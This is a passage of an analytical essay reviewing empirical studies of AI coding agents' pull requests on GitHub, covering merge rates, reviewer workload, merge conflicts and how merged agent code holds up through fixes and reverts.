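About 77% of the human pull requests in AIDev were merged. This rate comes from dividing the 5,081 merged pull requests that Ogenrwot and Businge analyzed by the total of 6,618 that Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) give for the same sample in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*. The agents' overall rate was slightly lower, at 71.5%, but Codex was above the human rate and the other four agents were far below it.

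The gap is wider in the Python data. Projects merged 84% to 86% of people's closed pull requests, depending on the period, and 78% of agents'. Excluding Codex, the merge rate for agents was 55%.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* compared pull requests by the same developers in the same projects. It also found that projects merged those made with Claude Code less often than the others, as Farrag notes in a review of earlier work. Most rejections with a stated reason had to do with the project's circumstances.

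People usually discard failed attempts before anyone else sees them, which raises their merge rate. Some agents can't do this, which lowers their merge rate compared with people's.

### What a merge rate counts

Suppose the shop's owner needs three attempts to get a good paging fix from an agent. With Codex's cloud version, the owner reviews each diff and opens a pull request only for the third, so the merge rate is 100%. If the owner assigns the issue to Copilot three times, Copilot opens three pull requests, and the merge rate is 33%. The agents did equally well, but only Copilot's two failures are public.

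The speed of merging also suggests that many decisions are made before the pull request is opened. Russo calculated that 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests in the subset were merged within six minutes of opening. Among those that received no review or comment, the share was 80%. Those that did receive a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge.

A reviewer could read the five-line paging fix in six minutes, but the median agent pull request changes about 90 lines, which would take nearly half an hour to read at the recommended 200 lines an hour. So in many of these cases, either somebody read the diff before the pull request was opened or nobody read it closely. Some projects also use a bot to merge pull requests, and the records don't show which merges were automatic.

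The six-minute merges amount to roughly 13,900 pull requests. Projects merged about 51% of the remaining agent pull requests. That figure underestimates how often agents' work survives a proper review, because the calculation excludes only successes, but it shows how much the headline merge rate depends on merges that happened too quickly for anyone to think about them on GitHub.

Russo compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same repositories. Among those that had been merged or closed, 9.6% of the agents' were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of people's.

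### Who does the merging

Yoshioka and colleagues used a model to predict whether a pull request would be merged from 64 features, including its size, its description, its discussion and the account that submitted it. Facts about the submitter made up 76% of the model's explanatory power for agent pull requests and 69% for human ones. Reviews and discussion came second, at 5% and 7%.

Most of the model's predictive power came from one feature, whether the same account had submitted and integrated the pull request. When it had, the odds of a merge were 219 times as high for people's pull requests and 5,419 times as high for agents'. Effects that large are rare in this kind of data, and they suggest that the feature partly reveals the outcome. If the researchers identified the integrator from the record of who merged the pull request, only merged pull requests could have one, so the feature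 would already contain the outcome the model was meant to predict.

The account that opened the pull request also merged it in 77.5% of agents' merged pull requests and 57.6% of people's. Copilot can't merge its own work. If Devin's bot account didn't merge its own either, then the same account opened and merged about 97% of the merged pull requests from Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. In nearly every such case, the developer who ran the agent would also have accepted its work.

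Yoshioka and colleagues see a risk to independent oversight and suggest that projects require a third party's approval. The risk is real, but the data don't show how common the problem is, because an author can also merge a change after a colleague has approved it. Many teams normally do this, which is probably one reason the human figure is over half.

### How much depends on the project

Projects differ more in how they treat agents' pull requests than in how they treat people's. Russo studied 280 repositories that had enough of both and found that the variance between repositories in how readily they rejected pull requests was 2.4 times as large for agents' as for people's.

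If an average repository rejects 20% of the pull requests it decides on, Russo's figures imply that a repository one standard deviation stricter would reject about 43% of agents' pull requests, and one that is one standard deviation more lenient would reject about 8%. For people's pull requests, the rates would be roughly 33% and 11%. A merge rate of 70% could therefore belong to a weak agent in lenient projects or a strong one in strict projects.

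The role of the person who started the agent explained only about a tenth of the differences in rejection between repositories when Russo tested whether owners accept their own agents' work more readily than strangers'. The test may have missed some of the effect because the role was unknown for a fifth of the agent pull requests, almost all of these from Devin. The kind of work people give agents in each project may also explain part of the difference, since agents' pull requests vary more in size between repositories than people's do, and their size is settled before review.

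### Reviews and force pushes

Nachuma and Zibran compared merged pull requests with closed ones, adjusting for which agent wrote them. Receiving at least one review was the factor most strongly correlated with merging. Adding tests and making more commits had no clear effect.

This seems to conflict with the fast merges, most of which had no review. One explanation is that a pull request nobody looks at is usually closed eventually, unless its author merges it. Another is that GitHub records an approval as a review, so every merged pull request in a project that requires approvals has a review, even if that review did not improve the code.

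Yoshioka and colleagues found that each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of a merge for people's pull requests and 2.8% lower odds for agents'. Over ten comments, that compounds to about 30% higher odds for people's and 25% lower for agents'. They suggest that a long discussion of an agent's change reflects how much was wrong with it.

Nachuma and Zibran read 60 agent pull requests, half of them merged, and concluded that all 30 merged ones succeeded because reviewers gave concrete feedback and the agent revised its work. But they selected the sample partly by deliberate choice rather than at random, and other evidence suggests that agent pull requests are not usually merged this way. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 364 merged agent pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars. The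 agent had revised its work after feedback in only 28 of them. Reviewers had added their own commits in another 28, and 288 showed neither.

The few merged pull requests that needed changes during review came almost entirely from Copilot and Devin. In this sample, agents or reviewers changed 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests and one of Codex's 167. A merged Copilot pull request may therefore contain a reviewer's own fixes. For example, in the project primer/view_components, a reviewer corrected the code and merged it without asking the agent for another version.

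Pull requests with force pushes were less likely to be merged. A force push replaces the commits on a branch with a rewritten history. If one happens after the shop's reviewer has commented on the new `page_count`, the comments may refer to code that is no longer there, and the reviewer has to work out what changed. Nachuma and Zibran attribute the lower merge rate to this extra work, though they point out that some projects ask contributors to tidy a branch's history before merging. Force pushes may also be more common when a change has gone badly and someone starts again.

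### Size and failing checks

Larger agent pull requests are less likely to be merged, but the effect is modest. Ehsani and colleagues compared merged and unmerged agent pull requests and found a Cliff's delta of 0.17 for changed lines and 0.10 for changed files. This means that if you picked one merged and one unmerged pull request at random, the unmerged one would have more changed lines about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if size made no difference.

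The coefficient in Ehsani and colleagues' model implies that 1,000 additional changed lines lower the odds of a merge by about 0.3%. The paper instead reports a drop of about 1% per line, which appears to be a rounding error. At that rate, a 100-line pull request would have about 63% lower odds than an almost empty one. But 0.3% is probably too low for ordinary pull requests, because the model uses raw line counts, so a few enormous pull requests can dominate the estimate.

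Nachuma and Zibran scaled the line counts and adjusted for the agent and for whether anyone had reviewed the change, and larger changes still merged less often. Farrag cites another study, by Destefanis and colleagues (2026), in which larger changes were less likely to merge for every agent. Different tasks could explain part of this, since a new feature takes more lines than a documentation fix and may meet more objections for reasons other than size. None of these comparisons shows that the same change would have merged if the agent had split it.

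Failing CI checks are a better predictor of whether a pull request is merged. Unmerged pull requests had more failed checks than merged ones (delta of 0.24), and each additional failure was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging. This is expected if projects require checks to pass before merging, though in some cases people may have lost interest in the pull request first and never fixed the failures.

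### Why projects close the others

Three groups of researchers read closed agent pull requests one at a time and recorded the main reason for each closure. All three took their samples from AIDev, but they sorted the reasons differently. Grouping their categories makes the results roughly comparable:

| | Ehsani and colleagues | Alam and colleagues | Peralta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 562, all kinds of task | 326 bug fixes | 353, repositories with 500 or more stars |
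| Failing checks, or wrong or incomplete code | 24% | 39% | 36% |
| Duplicate, outdated or unwanted work | 30% | 30% | 31%, including inactivity |
| Inactivity, no response or no visible reason | 41% | 18% | 33%, excluding inactivity |
| Other | 6% | 13% | None |

Ehsani and colleagues call the largest group in their sample "reviewer abandonment". It contains 228 pull requests that were closed before anybody had responded meaningfully, with activity only from bots. The record fits other explanations just as well as the neglect that the name implies. If someone working alone asks Codex for a fix, dislikes the result and closes the pull request, they have nobody to write an explanation for. That closure would be counted as abandonment even though it was a rejection, perhaps for bad code.

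The second-largest group is 142 duplicates, whose work already existed in another pull request. In one example, the project had combined several related changes into a single pull request and closed the originals. Alam and colleagues found that the most common reason for closing bug fixes, at 22%, was that another pull request had already solved the issue. A maintainer with two fixes for one bug has to close one, even if both are correct. Agents make duplicates more likely because a delegator can easily start several attempts at the same task, and each unused attempt counts as a failure. But some projects may also have replaced a poor fix with a better one, in which case the "duplicate" label doesn't show that the code had a problem.

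Unwanted features were a rarer reason, accounting for 24 of the 562 pull requests. This group includes objections to how the work was submitted, such as "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs." Another four pull requests were closed over licensing. Some projects ask contributors to sign an agreement about the rights to their code, and an agent has no legal standing to sign one.

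Faults in the code mostly show up as failing checks. Ehsani and colleagues attributed 99 closures to failed builds or tests, 19 to incorrect code and 15 to incomplete code. In the bug-fix sample, 18% of closures followed failing tests and 15% followed a wrong or incomplete fix, while failed builds caused only 2%. The agents' code usually built, and its faults showed up later, in tests or review.

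The agents also differed in why their pull requests were closed. Of the 59 bug fixes that projects closed because of failing tests, 50 came from Codex. Of the 30 that closed automatically after long inactivity, 27 came from Devin. Some rows in Alam and colleagues' breakdown by agent don't add up to the totals, but these two do. The result for Devin suggests that many of its fixes waited until a bot closed them. That would also lower its merge rate in any comparison that leaves out open pull requests, because Devin's neglected pull requests count as closed, while Copilot's stay open and are excluded.

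A closed pull request can still have been useful. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe a Codex pull request in the Kiln project that stayed open for about five weeks before a developer closed it as incomplete. The developer had written that "Codex did a decent job, but I had to fix a lot".

### Closures without a reason

The share of pull requests closed without a stated reason ranges from 4% to 41% in these studies, largely because the researchers defined it differently. Alam and colleagues found no explanation for only 13 of 326 pull requests (4%), but they counted inactivity and a lack of any review as reasons. If those cases are counted as unexplained, the share is 18%. They also followed links to issues and other pull requests, which can reveal a duplicate that nobody mentioned.

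Peralta and colleagues labelled the reason for closing a pull request "unknown" when the comments, the CI results and the circumstances of the closure gave no reliable sign of it. This applied to a third of their sample. Often, somebody had closed the pull request without a comment, but the reason can be unclear even after a discussion. In dotnet/aspire, for example, a Copilot pull request had a long discussion, several commits and repeated CI runs before somebody closed it without merging.

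Peralta and colleagues conclude that rejections greatly overstate how often agents fail, since only 36% of the closed pull requests showed a clear failure. This conclusion is right for closures with another visible cause, such as a duplicate. It doesn't follow for the third of closures whose cause is unknown, because that code may have been good or bad. If all of those were failures, the failure rate among closed pull requests would be 69%.

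Closed pull requests made up 21.6% of the subset. If visible faults in the code accounted for 24% to 39% of these closures, they would explain the closure of only 5% to 8% of all agent pull requests. This estimate is rough because none of the three samples represents the whole subset, and it leaves out faults in code that projects merged.

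## How much work do agent pull requests give reviewers?

The large studies of agent pull requests did not time reviewers, so researchers estimate the work from GitHub records. By that estimate, agents gave reviewers little work on most public projects in mid-2025. The median project received one or two agent pull requests in three months, and people left written feedback on only about a fifth of agent pull requests. But a few projects received hundreds. At one company whose developers nearly doubled their output of pull requests, the number each reviewer had to handle doubled too.

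### What GitHub records about a review

Researchers usually estimate review burden from the number of comments, the rounds of review, the waiting time and the commits that people add. GitHub doesn't record how long anyone spent reading.

Suppose three people review fixes like the shop's paging fix. The first searches the repository for other uses of `page_count`, finds the New arrivals box after 20 minutes and leaves one comment. The second spends 20 minutes searching the same way, finds nothing wrong and approves. The third approves after ten seconds. GitHub shows one comment for the first review and none for the other two. A pull request can therefore have no comments because the code was good, because the reviewer trusted the author, or because nobody looked at it.

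Waiting time is also a poor measure of reviewers' work. If someone opens a pull request on Friday evening and a colleague merges it on Monday morning, it has waited about 60 hours for a review that may have taken ten minutes. Counting review rounds has a similar problem, because a round can be a request to rename a variable or to start again. Agents also answer quickly, so a reviewer may send small corrections one at a time, which adds rounds but little work. Commits by people show that someone did some work, but Codex's commits often carry no sign of the agent and can be mistaken for a person's.

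Counts of review activity also greatly overstate how much people did when bots are included. At a company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), bots produced about 38% of the review records and about half of all comments.

### One person per pull request

*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) sorts 25,264 agent pull requests from AIDev's popular subset by who took part in them. The pull requests came from Codex, Copilot and Claude Code between May and July 2025, and projects had merged or closed all of them. In 78.9%, one person both reviewed the change and committed code to it. In another 9.8%, one person reviewed it and nobody else added code. Two or more people took part in the remaining 11.3%.

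The 78.9% figure suggests that developers routinely repair their agents' code, but it is hard to reconcile with another study of the same data. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined all 33,596 pull requests in the subset and found that a person took part in reviewing only 15.9%. Another 61.4% had no recorded review, and the rest had only AI reviewers.

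The likely explanation is how Raida and Hou identified human commits. They treated a commit as human unless its author, committer or message contained a word such as "codex" or "copilot". A developer who asked Codex for a change and then merged it could therefore be counted as having written part of it. Codex opened about 80% of the three agents' pull requests in the subset, which is close to the size of Raida and Hou's largest group. If this is what happened, the 78.9% mostly counts people who accepted their own agent's work and doesn't show how often they edited the code. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* describes the typical developer as reading the agent's code, fixing what needs fixing and merging it, which goes further than the data support.

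Duma and colleagues, by contrast, probably undercount reviews. They analyzed 39,122 comments, exactly the number that Watanabe and colleagues give for AIDev's table of general comments on pull requests. Watanabe and colleagues also used 28,875 formal reviews and 26,868 comments on particular lines, and found written feedback from a person on 7,408 pull requests, or 22%. Duma and colleagues acknowledge that they counted pull requests approved without comment as unreviewed.

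Many pull requests go unreviewed, whether agents or people wrote them. In the first version of AIDev, Li and colleagues found no explicit review on 58.2% of agents' pull requests and 75.3% of people's. Duma and colleagues compared the two within the same repositories and found that a person visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of all agент pull requests and 30.8% of all those written by people.

In those repositories, though, 26% of human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling Copilot to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on pull requests written by people. Writing such an instruction takes effort, but it doesn't always show that the person evaluated the code. The remaining comments aren't all evaluations either, since they include "lgtm" (looks good to me).

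### Where the pull requests go

The work is unevenly spread across projects. Raida and Hou counted 343 small projects (up to five contributors), 456 medium ones and 1,562 large ones, and in each group the median was one or two agent pull requests in the three months. They report an average of 50.2 for small projects, 5.6 for medium ones and 6.7 for large ones. Those averages can't all be right, because together they imply about 30,000 pull requests, more than the sample contains. Still, an average so far above the median suggests that a few small projects use agents very heavily.

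Only 25 of the 2,361 projects had more than 36 agent pull requests per participant in the three months. Raida and Hou took the threshold of 36 from an industry estimate of how many pull requests a developer normally produces. Raida told Help Net Security that even small teams with more than 30 agent pull requests mostly kept to one reviewer.

Raida also reported that projects merged 81.2% of pull requests with one reviewer and 80.3% of those with several people. This is weak evidence that a second person makes no difference, because single reviewers mostly handled new features, while several people were more often involved in fixes.

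### Merging without review became rarer

The data above end in the summer of 2025. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed 2,860 public repositories until February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the rate for pull requests written by people, which stayed at about 14%.

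The early figure came from a minority of projects. In every month, the median project merged almost nothing without review. The share of projects that merged all their agent pull requests unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Projects that skipped reviews seemed to choose by risk, since they skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but 25% of their bug fixes.

The median time to merge an agent's pull request also rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours, so people may have begun to look more carefully. But Agarwal and colleagues count a pull request as reviewed even if the only person who took part was the one who gave the agent the task, so the no-review rate would also fall if more people used comments to steer their agents. The mix of agents may also have changed. Codex was new in May 2025, and its users often settle on a diff before opening a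 pull request.

Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and others that found an opposing trend, in which reviewers approved more and commented less as they gained experience with agents' work. Both trends could be real if people are looking at more pull requests but examining each one less closely.

Whether review became more independent depends on how one classifies the delegator. Averaged over projects and the whole period, the people who took part in the review of merged pull requests were:

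| Who took part | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the delegator or author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The 34.5% figure is far above February's because it includes the early months and weights all projects equally, whether they have five pull requests or 500.

If the agent is the author, the delegator counts as an independent reader, and 65.5% of agents' pull requests had an independent reader, compared with 48.0% of people's. If the agent is only a tool, the delegator is reviewing their own work, and the agents' share falls to 25.4%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible. The delegator can catch the agent's mistakes, but a delegator who forgot about the New arrivals box when describing the paging task will probably forget it again when reading the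 diff. If nobody else reviews the diff, the rest of the team also doesn't learn that the function changed.

### Comments for each agent

Watanabe and colleagues counted comments and reviews by people after removing bots and empty entries. Dividing their counts by the number of pull requests gives an average for each agent:

| Agent | Comments and reviews by people | Pull requests | Per pull request |
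|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 16,581 | 4,970 | 3.3 |
| Claude Code | 902 | 459 | 2.0 |
| Devin | 6,603 | 4,827 | 1.4 |
| Cursor | 1,254 | 1,541 | 0.8 |
| Codex | 3,621 | 21,799 | 0.2 |

*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports lower figures. Copilot's pull requests received an average of 1.31 human comments and Codex's received 0.05, with no comments on 98.2% of Codex's. In both studies, Copilot's pull requests received at least 20 times as many comments as Codex's.

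Someone who gives a task to Codex's cloud version can ask for changes before there is a pull request. When Copilot is assigned an issue, the same requests appear as public comments, so its work isn't necessarily 20 times as hard to review.

Comparisons of agents' and people's pull requests give mixed results. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that, in Python projects, every agent except Codex received more comments on average than people did. But Agarwal and colleagues found no review comments on 50.2% of agents' merged pull requests and 37.9% of people's. These findings can both be true if many agent pull requests draw no comments while a few lead to very long discussions, though the studies also cover different projects and periods.

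In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Zhong and others analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-generated code than human-written code. If human-written code took two rounds on average, that would be about one extra round for every four reviews.

### Predicting which pull requests will take effort

Maintainers with limited time would like to know in advance which pull requests will take a lot of work to review. Dao, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, trained a model to identify the 20% of agent pull requests that would receive the most reviews and comments. The model used only information available when the pull request opened, such as the number of lines and the file types.

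In tests on later pull requests, the model ranked a high-effort pull request above one that was not high-effort 96% of the time. Ranking by size alone was right 93% of the time. Ranking by the wording of the title and description was right only 52% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers estimate that a maintainer who looked only at the top-ranked 20% of pull requests would cover 69% of all comments and reviews.

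For repositories the model had not seen in training, the figure fell to 83%, and for size alone to 65%. The model did worse within a single repository, which is the case that matters to a maintainer. The median there was 71%, and in a quarter of repositories the figure was 42% or lower, which is worse than guessing. Much of the model's success therefore seems to come from telling projects with long discussions from projects without them. The model also predicts the number of comments, so a 2,000-line change that somebody approved without commenting counts as no effort, even if they spent a day reading it.

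Dao and colleagues also looked for "ghosting", in which a person gives feedback on a pull request and no new commit follows for more than 14 days. They considered only pull requests that projects later rejected. Ghosting clearly happens, but the paper gives conflicting rates. In one place it reports 3.8% of 2,364 rejected pull requests with human feedback, or about 90, with rates of 10.0% for Codex and 2.3% for Copilot. Elsewhere it reports about 65%, which would be more than 1,500.

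Even a reliable rate would be weak evidence about the agents themselves. An agent normally does nothing until somebody starts it, so a pull request may go without a reply because the person who delegated the work has moved on. Some feedback also needs no new commit, such as a maintainer saying that the project doesn't want the feature. But if a maintainer spent half an hour explaining what to fix and nobody followed up, that explanation went unused.

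### Merge conflicts

A merge conflict adds work that the original diff doesn't show. Someone has to decide how to combine the two versions of the code, and a reviewer should then read the result.

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, tried to merge 107,026 agent pull requests from AIDev into their projects and got conflicts in 27.67%. A typical conflict affected two files. They tested only pull requests that were still open or had been closed without merging, because Git doesn't record conflicts that people resolved before merging. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, mistakenly cite the figure as a rate for all agent pull requests.

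The conflict rate across all agent pull requests is probably much lower. AIDev has 932,791 of them, and Ogenrwot and Businge identified 142,652 as unmerged. If 27.67% of the unmerged ones conflicted, that is about 4% of the total, plus an unknown number of merged ones whose conflicts somebody had already fixed. Some conflicts may also have arisen because pull requests were left open while the project changed. Ogenrwot and Businge tested closed pull requests against the project as it stood at closing, but they tested open ones against a version from 2026, by which time those pull requests were at least five months old.

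The smallest pull requests were the least likely to have merge conflicts. About 10% of those with around two changed lines conflicted, compared with nearly 30% of those with around 25. The rate levelled off at 32% to 33% for pull requests of 46 to 185 lines and fell slightly for larger ones. Splitting a 185-line change into four would therefore probably not make each piece much less likely to conflict.

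The agents' merge conflict rates ranged from 15% for Copilot to 32% for Codex. Codex's high rate may partly reflect how people use it. If someone opens pull requests for three attempts at the same fix and merges one, the other two will probably conflict with it.

Xu and colleagues found that 79.4% of the pull requests in AIDev's popular subset were open at the same time as another agent pull request in the same repository. They took one overlapping pair from each of 716 repositories and tried to merge the two. Pairs by the same agent conflicted 19.8% of the time and pairs by different agents 41.7%, but only 0.5% of all overlapping pairs came from different agents. In about two-fifths of the conflicts, one pull request deleted a file that the other edited, or both created a file with the same name.

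Neither study tested people's pull requests in the same way. Ogenrwot and Businge cite a study of 2,731 Java projects that predates coding agents, in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual work. That figure covers merges of any two branches, not only pull requests.

Git also detects only conflicts in the text. Suppose one agent fixes `page_count` while another adds a "Recently restocked" box in a new file, copying the old `+ 1` from the New arrivals box. The two pull requests share no file, so Git merges them without reporting a conflict, and the new box is empty. Both diffs could have been correct when their reviewers approved them.

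### A company that asked for twice as many pull requests

Workplace studies can show the effects of a company-wide rise in pull requests. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within a year. He and his colleagues analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there, from January 2024 to April 2026. Because the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, the researchers regard their results as closer to an upper bound than an average.

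Pull requests per developer had nearly doubled by April 2026. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using the tools and had doubled after about nine months. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

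This design controls for lasting differences between people, such as some developers always being faster, and for changes that affected everyone, such as a quiet December. But developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. If someone took up AI just as a busy project began, the estimate would include the project's pull requests in AI's effect. He and colleagues therefore consider the direction of the effect well supported but its exact size uncertain.

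The company had also announced that it was using pull requests as its measure, which gave developers a reason to split their work into more of them. He and colleagues found that the added pull requests were larger, so splitting was not the main cause of the increase. The number of pull requests is still only a rough measure of what the developers achieved.

The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, as one would expect if the same people write and review the code. The added pull requests were larger, so the number of lines per reviewer probably more than doubled. Within months of the announcement, AI reviewers were covering more pull requests than people were, and people increasingly approved changes without a comment. The rates of reverts and later fixes stayed flat, which is some reassurance about the code but does not show how carefully anyone read it.

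He et al. cite a larger study by Heilman and others of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, who produced about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. Comparing each engineer's own weeks also removes differences between people. But engineers with a lot of code to write will probably use AI more and open more pull requests in the same week, so some of the 40% may not come from AI making them faster.

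### How many lines one person can read

Suppose an engineer's agents open five pull requests a day, each with 400 changed lines of new code. At 400 lines an hour, near the top speed that Smart Bear recommends, reading them takes five hours, however quickly the agents wrote them. If the reviewer has two hours a day for reviews, three pull requests are left over each day, or 15 by the end of a five-day week. At 200 lines an hour, the rate recommended in the Personal Software Process, reading all five would take ten hours.

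Most public projects in the 2025 data were far below this point. At 400 lines an hour, reading a median agent pull request of about 90 lines takes 14 minutes, so a project that received two in three months needed less than half an hour of reading. Even at 36 pull requests per person, which only 25 projects exceeded, reading would take about eight hours over the three months. The real total would be higher, because a few very large pull requests raise the average well above the median.

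The calculation overstates the load when nobody needs to read every line closely. A reviewer can skim 400 moved lines in a few minutes, and Google's software can accept parts of a large automated change that match an approved pattern. If five agents attempt the same task, the reviewer may reject four of the attempts after a glance. In the Bun port, tests and other agents did most of the checking.

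People can also save time by trusting the agent and reading less of its code, but any defects in the unread lines remain. A team that reviews five pull requests of new code in an hour is reading 2,000 lines an hour, which is five times the speed in the example and far too fast for close reading.

The calculation can also understate the load, because it covers only one reading of the diff. It leaves out the search for other callers of `page_count`, the comments, and the second look after a revision or a merge conflict. If the agent rewrites a quarter of each pull request after the first round of review, the reviewer has another 500 lines to read, which takes 75 minutes.

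## Does merged agent code hold up?

By most measures, merged agent code has held up about as well as code written by people. In most analyses, the lines agents added lasted at least as long as people's. But in popular open-source projects in the first half of 2025, just under 4% of merged agent pull requests got a follow-up fix within 30 days, compared with just over 2% of people's. Results for reverts and security flaws vary by agent and by method, and nobody has shown how much review contributed to these outcomes.

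### What an approval leaves open

Even a careful reviewer could approve the shop's paging fix without noticing that it empties the New arrivals box, so an approval doesn't prove that the code is sound. Researchers therefore look at what happens to code after the merge, mostly with four measures. Suppose someone repairs the box a week later by deleting the `+ 1` in `new_arrivals.py`:

| Measure | What it can confuse with quality | Result for the paging fix |
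|---|---|---|
| Follow-up fixes (later pull requests that repair the change) | A busy project edits the same files often, for unrelated reasons | Nothing, if the search covers only the files that the paging fix changed |
| Reverts (later commits that undo the change) | Teams also undo sound code, for example after a redesign | Nothing, because the team kept the fix |
| Surviving warnings (complaints from code-checking tools that still apply) | A warning also disappears when someone deletes the code around it | Nothing, because the code breaks no rule that such a tool checks |
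| Lifetime (how long new lines stay unchanged) | Lines change because a project moves fast, and last because nobody works on them | A success, because the new lines stay as they are |

People write some of the code in merged agent pull requests. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) checked 325 of these pull requests by hand. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67% of them, the agent and a person had both made some in 22%, and a person had made them all in 6%. The history of the rest was unclear. If a reviewer corrected the agent's code before merging it, data on how the code held up afterward describe the corrected version.

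### Fixes within 30 days

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) started with 6,774 merged agent pull requests in AIDev, from 891 repositories with at least 500 stars. Its human baseline was 5,044 merged pull requests from AIDev's human sample, also from repositories with at least 500 stars.

A later pull request counted as a candidate fix if it merged in the same repository within 30 days, was labelled a fix in AIDev, and edited at least one of the same files, not counting boilerplate such as changelogs. Two of the researchers read 50 candidates to decide whether each directly fixed something the earlier pull request had introduced, and agreed on 45. They used those 45 to develop instructions for a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, which classified the other 4,716. A researcher then checked 100 more pairs and agreed with 54 of the 60 that the model had classified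 as fixes. The rate of agreement was 90% for both agents' and people's pull requests.

Of the 4,505 agent pull requests with a full 30 days of records, 22.9% had a candidate fix, meaning a later fix to the same file, but only 4.5% had a verified one. Counting every candidate would have overstated the rate of verified fixes about fivefold.

In the period with data on both agents and people, which ended on June 28, 2025, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests had a verified fix (74 of 2,012), compared with 2.34% of people's (95 of 4,063). In the 218 repositories that had both kinds, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's, with a 95% interval of 1.10 to 2.39. The excess is uncertain and small in absolute terms, at roughly one extra fix for every 75 merges. Half of the fixes came in the first week.

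Some of the gap may come from how people and agents submit fixes. A developer who notices a mistake in their own code may commit the fix straight to the main branch, which leaves no pull request to count. Someone who delegated the work to an agent is more likely to ask it for another pull request.

The search for fixes may also have favored human-written code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for fixes among the same two groups of pull requests, and AIDev has only a sample of people's pull requests, so they would have missed many fixes that people submitted. Since people fix most of the bugs in human-written code, this probably lowered the human figure more than the agents'.

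### Who writes the fixes

The agent that made the original change opened 69.6% of the 263 verified fixes to agents' work, people opened 27.4%, and other agents opened 3.0%. Copilot opened 95% of the fixes to its own work, and Codex opened 59% of the fixes to its own. People opened 89% of the fixes to people's work.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also looked at who wrote the commits in the fixes that agents opened, leaving out Codex because its commits rarely carry a marker identifying it. In the other 123 pull requests, agents wrote 87.4% of the commits on average, and all of them in 76.4% of the pull requests. The figures for the same agents' merged pull requests in general were lower, at 78.8% and 54.1%, perhaps because fixes are narrower and leave people less to add.

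These figures don't show who found the bug. "The same agent" means the same product, so if one developer used Codex to fix code that another developer's Codex wrote, that would count as an agent fixing its own work.

Other research found that people do much more of the maintenance. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab followed 2,070 commits that later modified agents' code and found that people had made 87.7% of them. That count includes every kind of modification, not just fixes. But when they counted follow-up pull requests within 30 days, as Takerngsaksiri's group did, agents still opened only 13% of the follow-ups to code from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code combined, and 26% of the follow-ups to Devin's code. One reason for the gap may be that agents do a larger share of the fixes than of other maintenance. The missing human pull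 requests are probably another, and if so, the 69.6% is too high.

### Reverts

A revert is a stronger sign of trouble than a small fix because somebody decided to take the change out. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked for reverts in the 90 days after each merge:

| Author | Merged pull requests | Share with a revert |
|---|---|---|
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
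| People | About 3,000 | 11.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |

Only the figures for Codex and Devin differ from people's by a statistically significant amount. If the table is right, Codex's changes are about half as likely to be reverted as people's.

However, Kraishan took only the most-changed file of each pull request and searched the messages of later commits to that file for signs of a revert. If an agent fixes `paging.py` in March and the team reverts someone else's change to `paging.py` in May, the March fix counts as reverted. This is probably part of the reason the rate for people's work is as high as 11.5%. The method also favors changes to files that nobody edits again, because those files have no later commits to search.

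The comparison with people also uses different sets of projects. The human pull requests come from 810 repositories that also had agent pull requests, but the Codex figure covers nearly all of its merged pull requests in AIDev's popular subset, many of them from other repositories. A developer who works alone may replace bad code without using the word "revert". Nachuma and Zibran decided against using reverts as a main outcome because reverts can also come from redesign and routine maintenance.

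### Warnings and security flaws

Static-analysis tools can report issues ranging from unused variables to passwords in the source code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu et al., 2026), which found that 22.7% of the issues agents introduced were still in the latest version of the repositories. Some of the other 77.3% may have disappeared because the code was deleted, not because anybody fixed them. Newer issues have also had less time to disappear. We can't conclude much about agents from this figure alone, because people also leave warnings in their code and may leave just as many.

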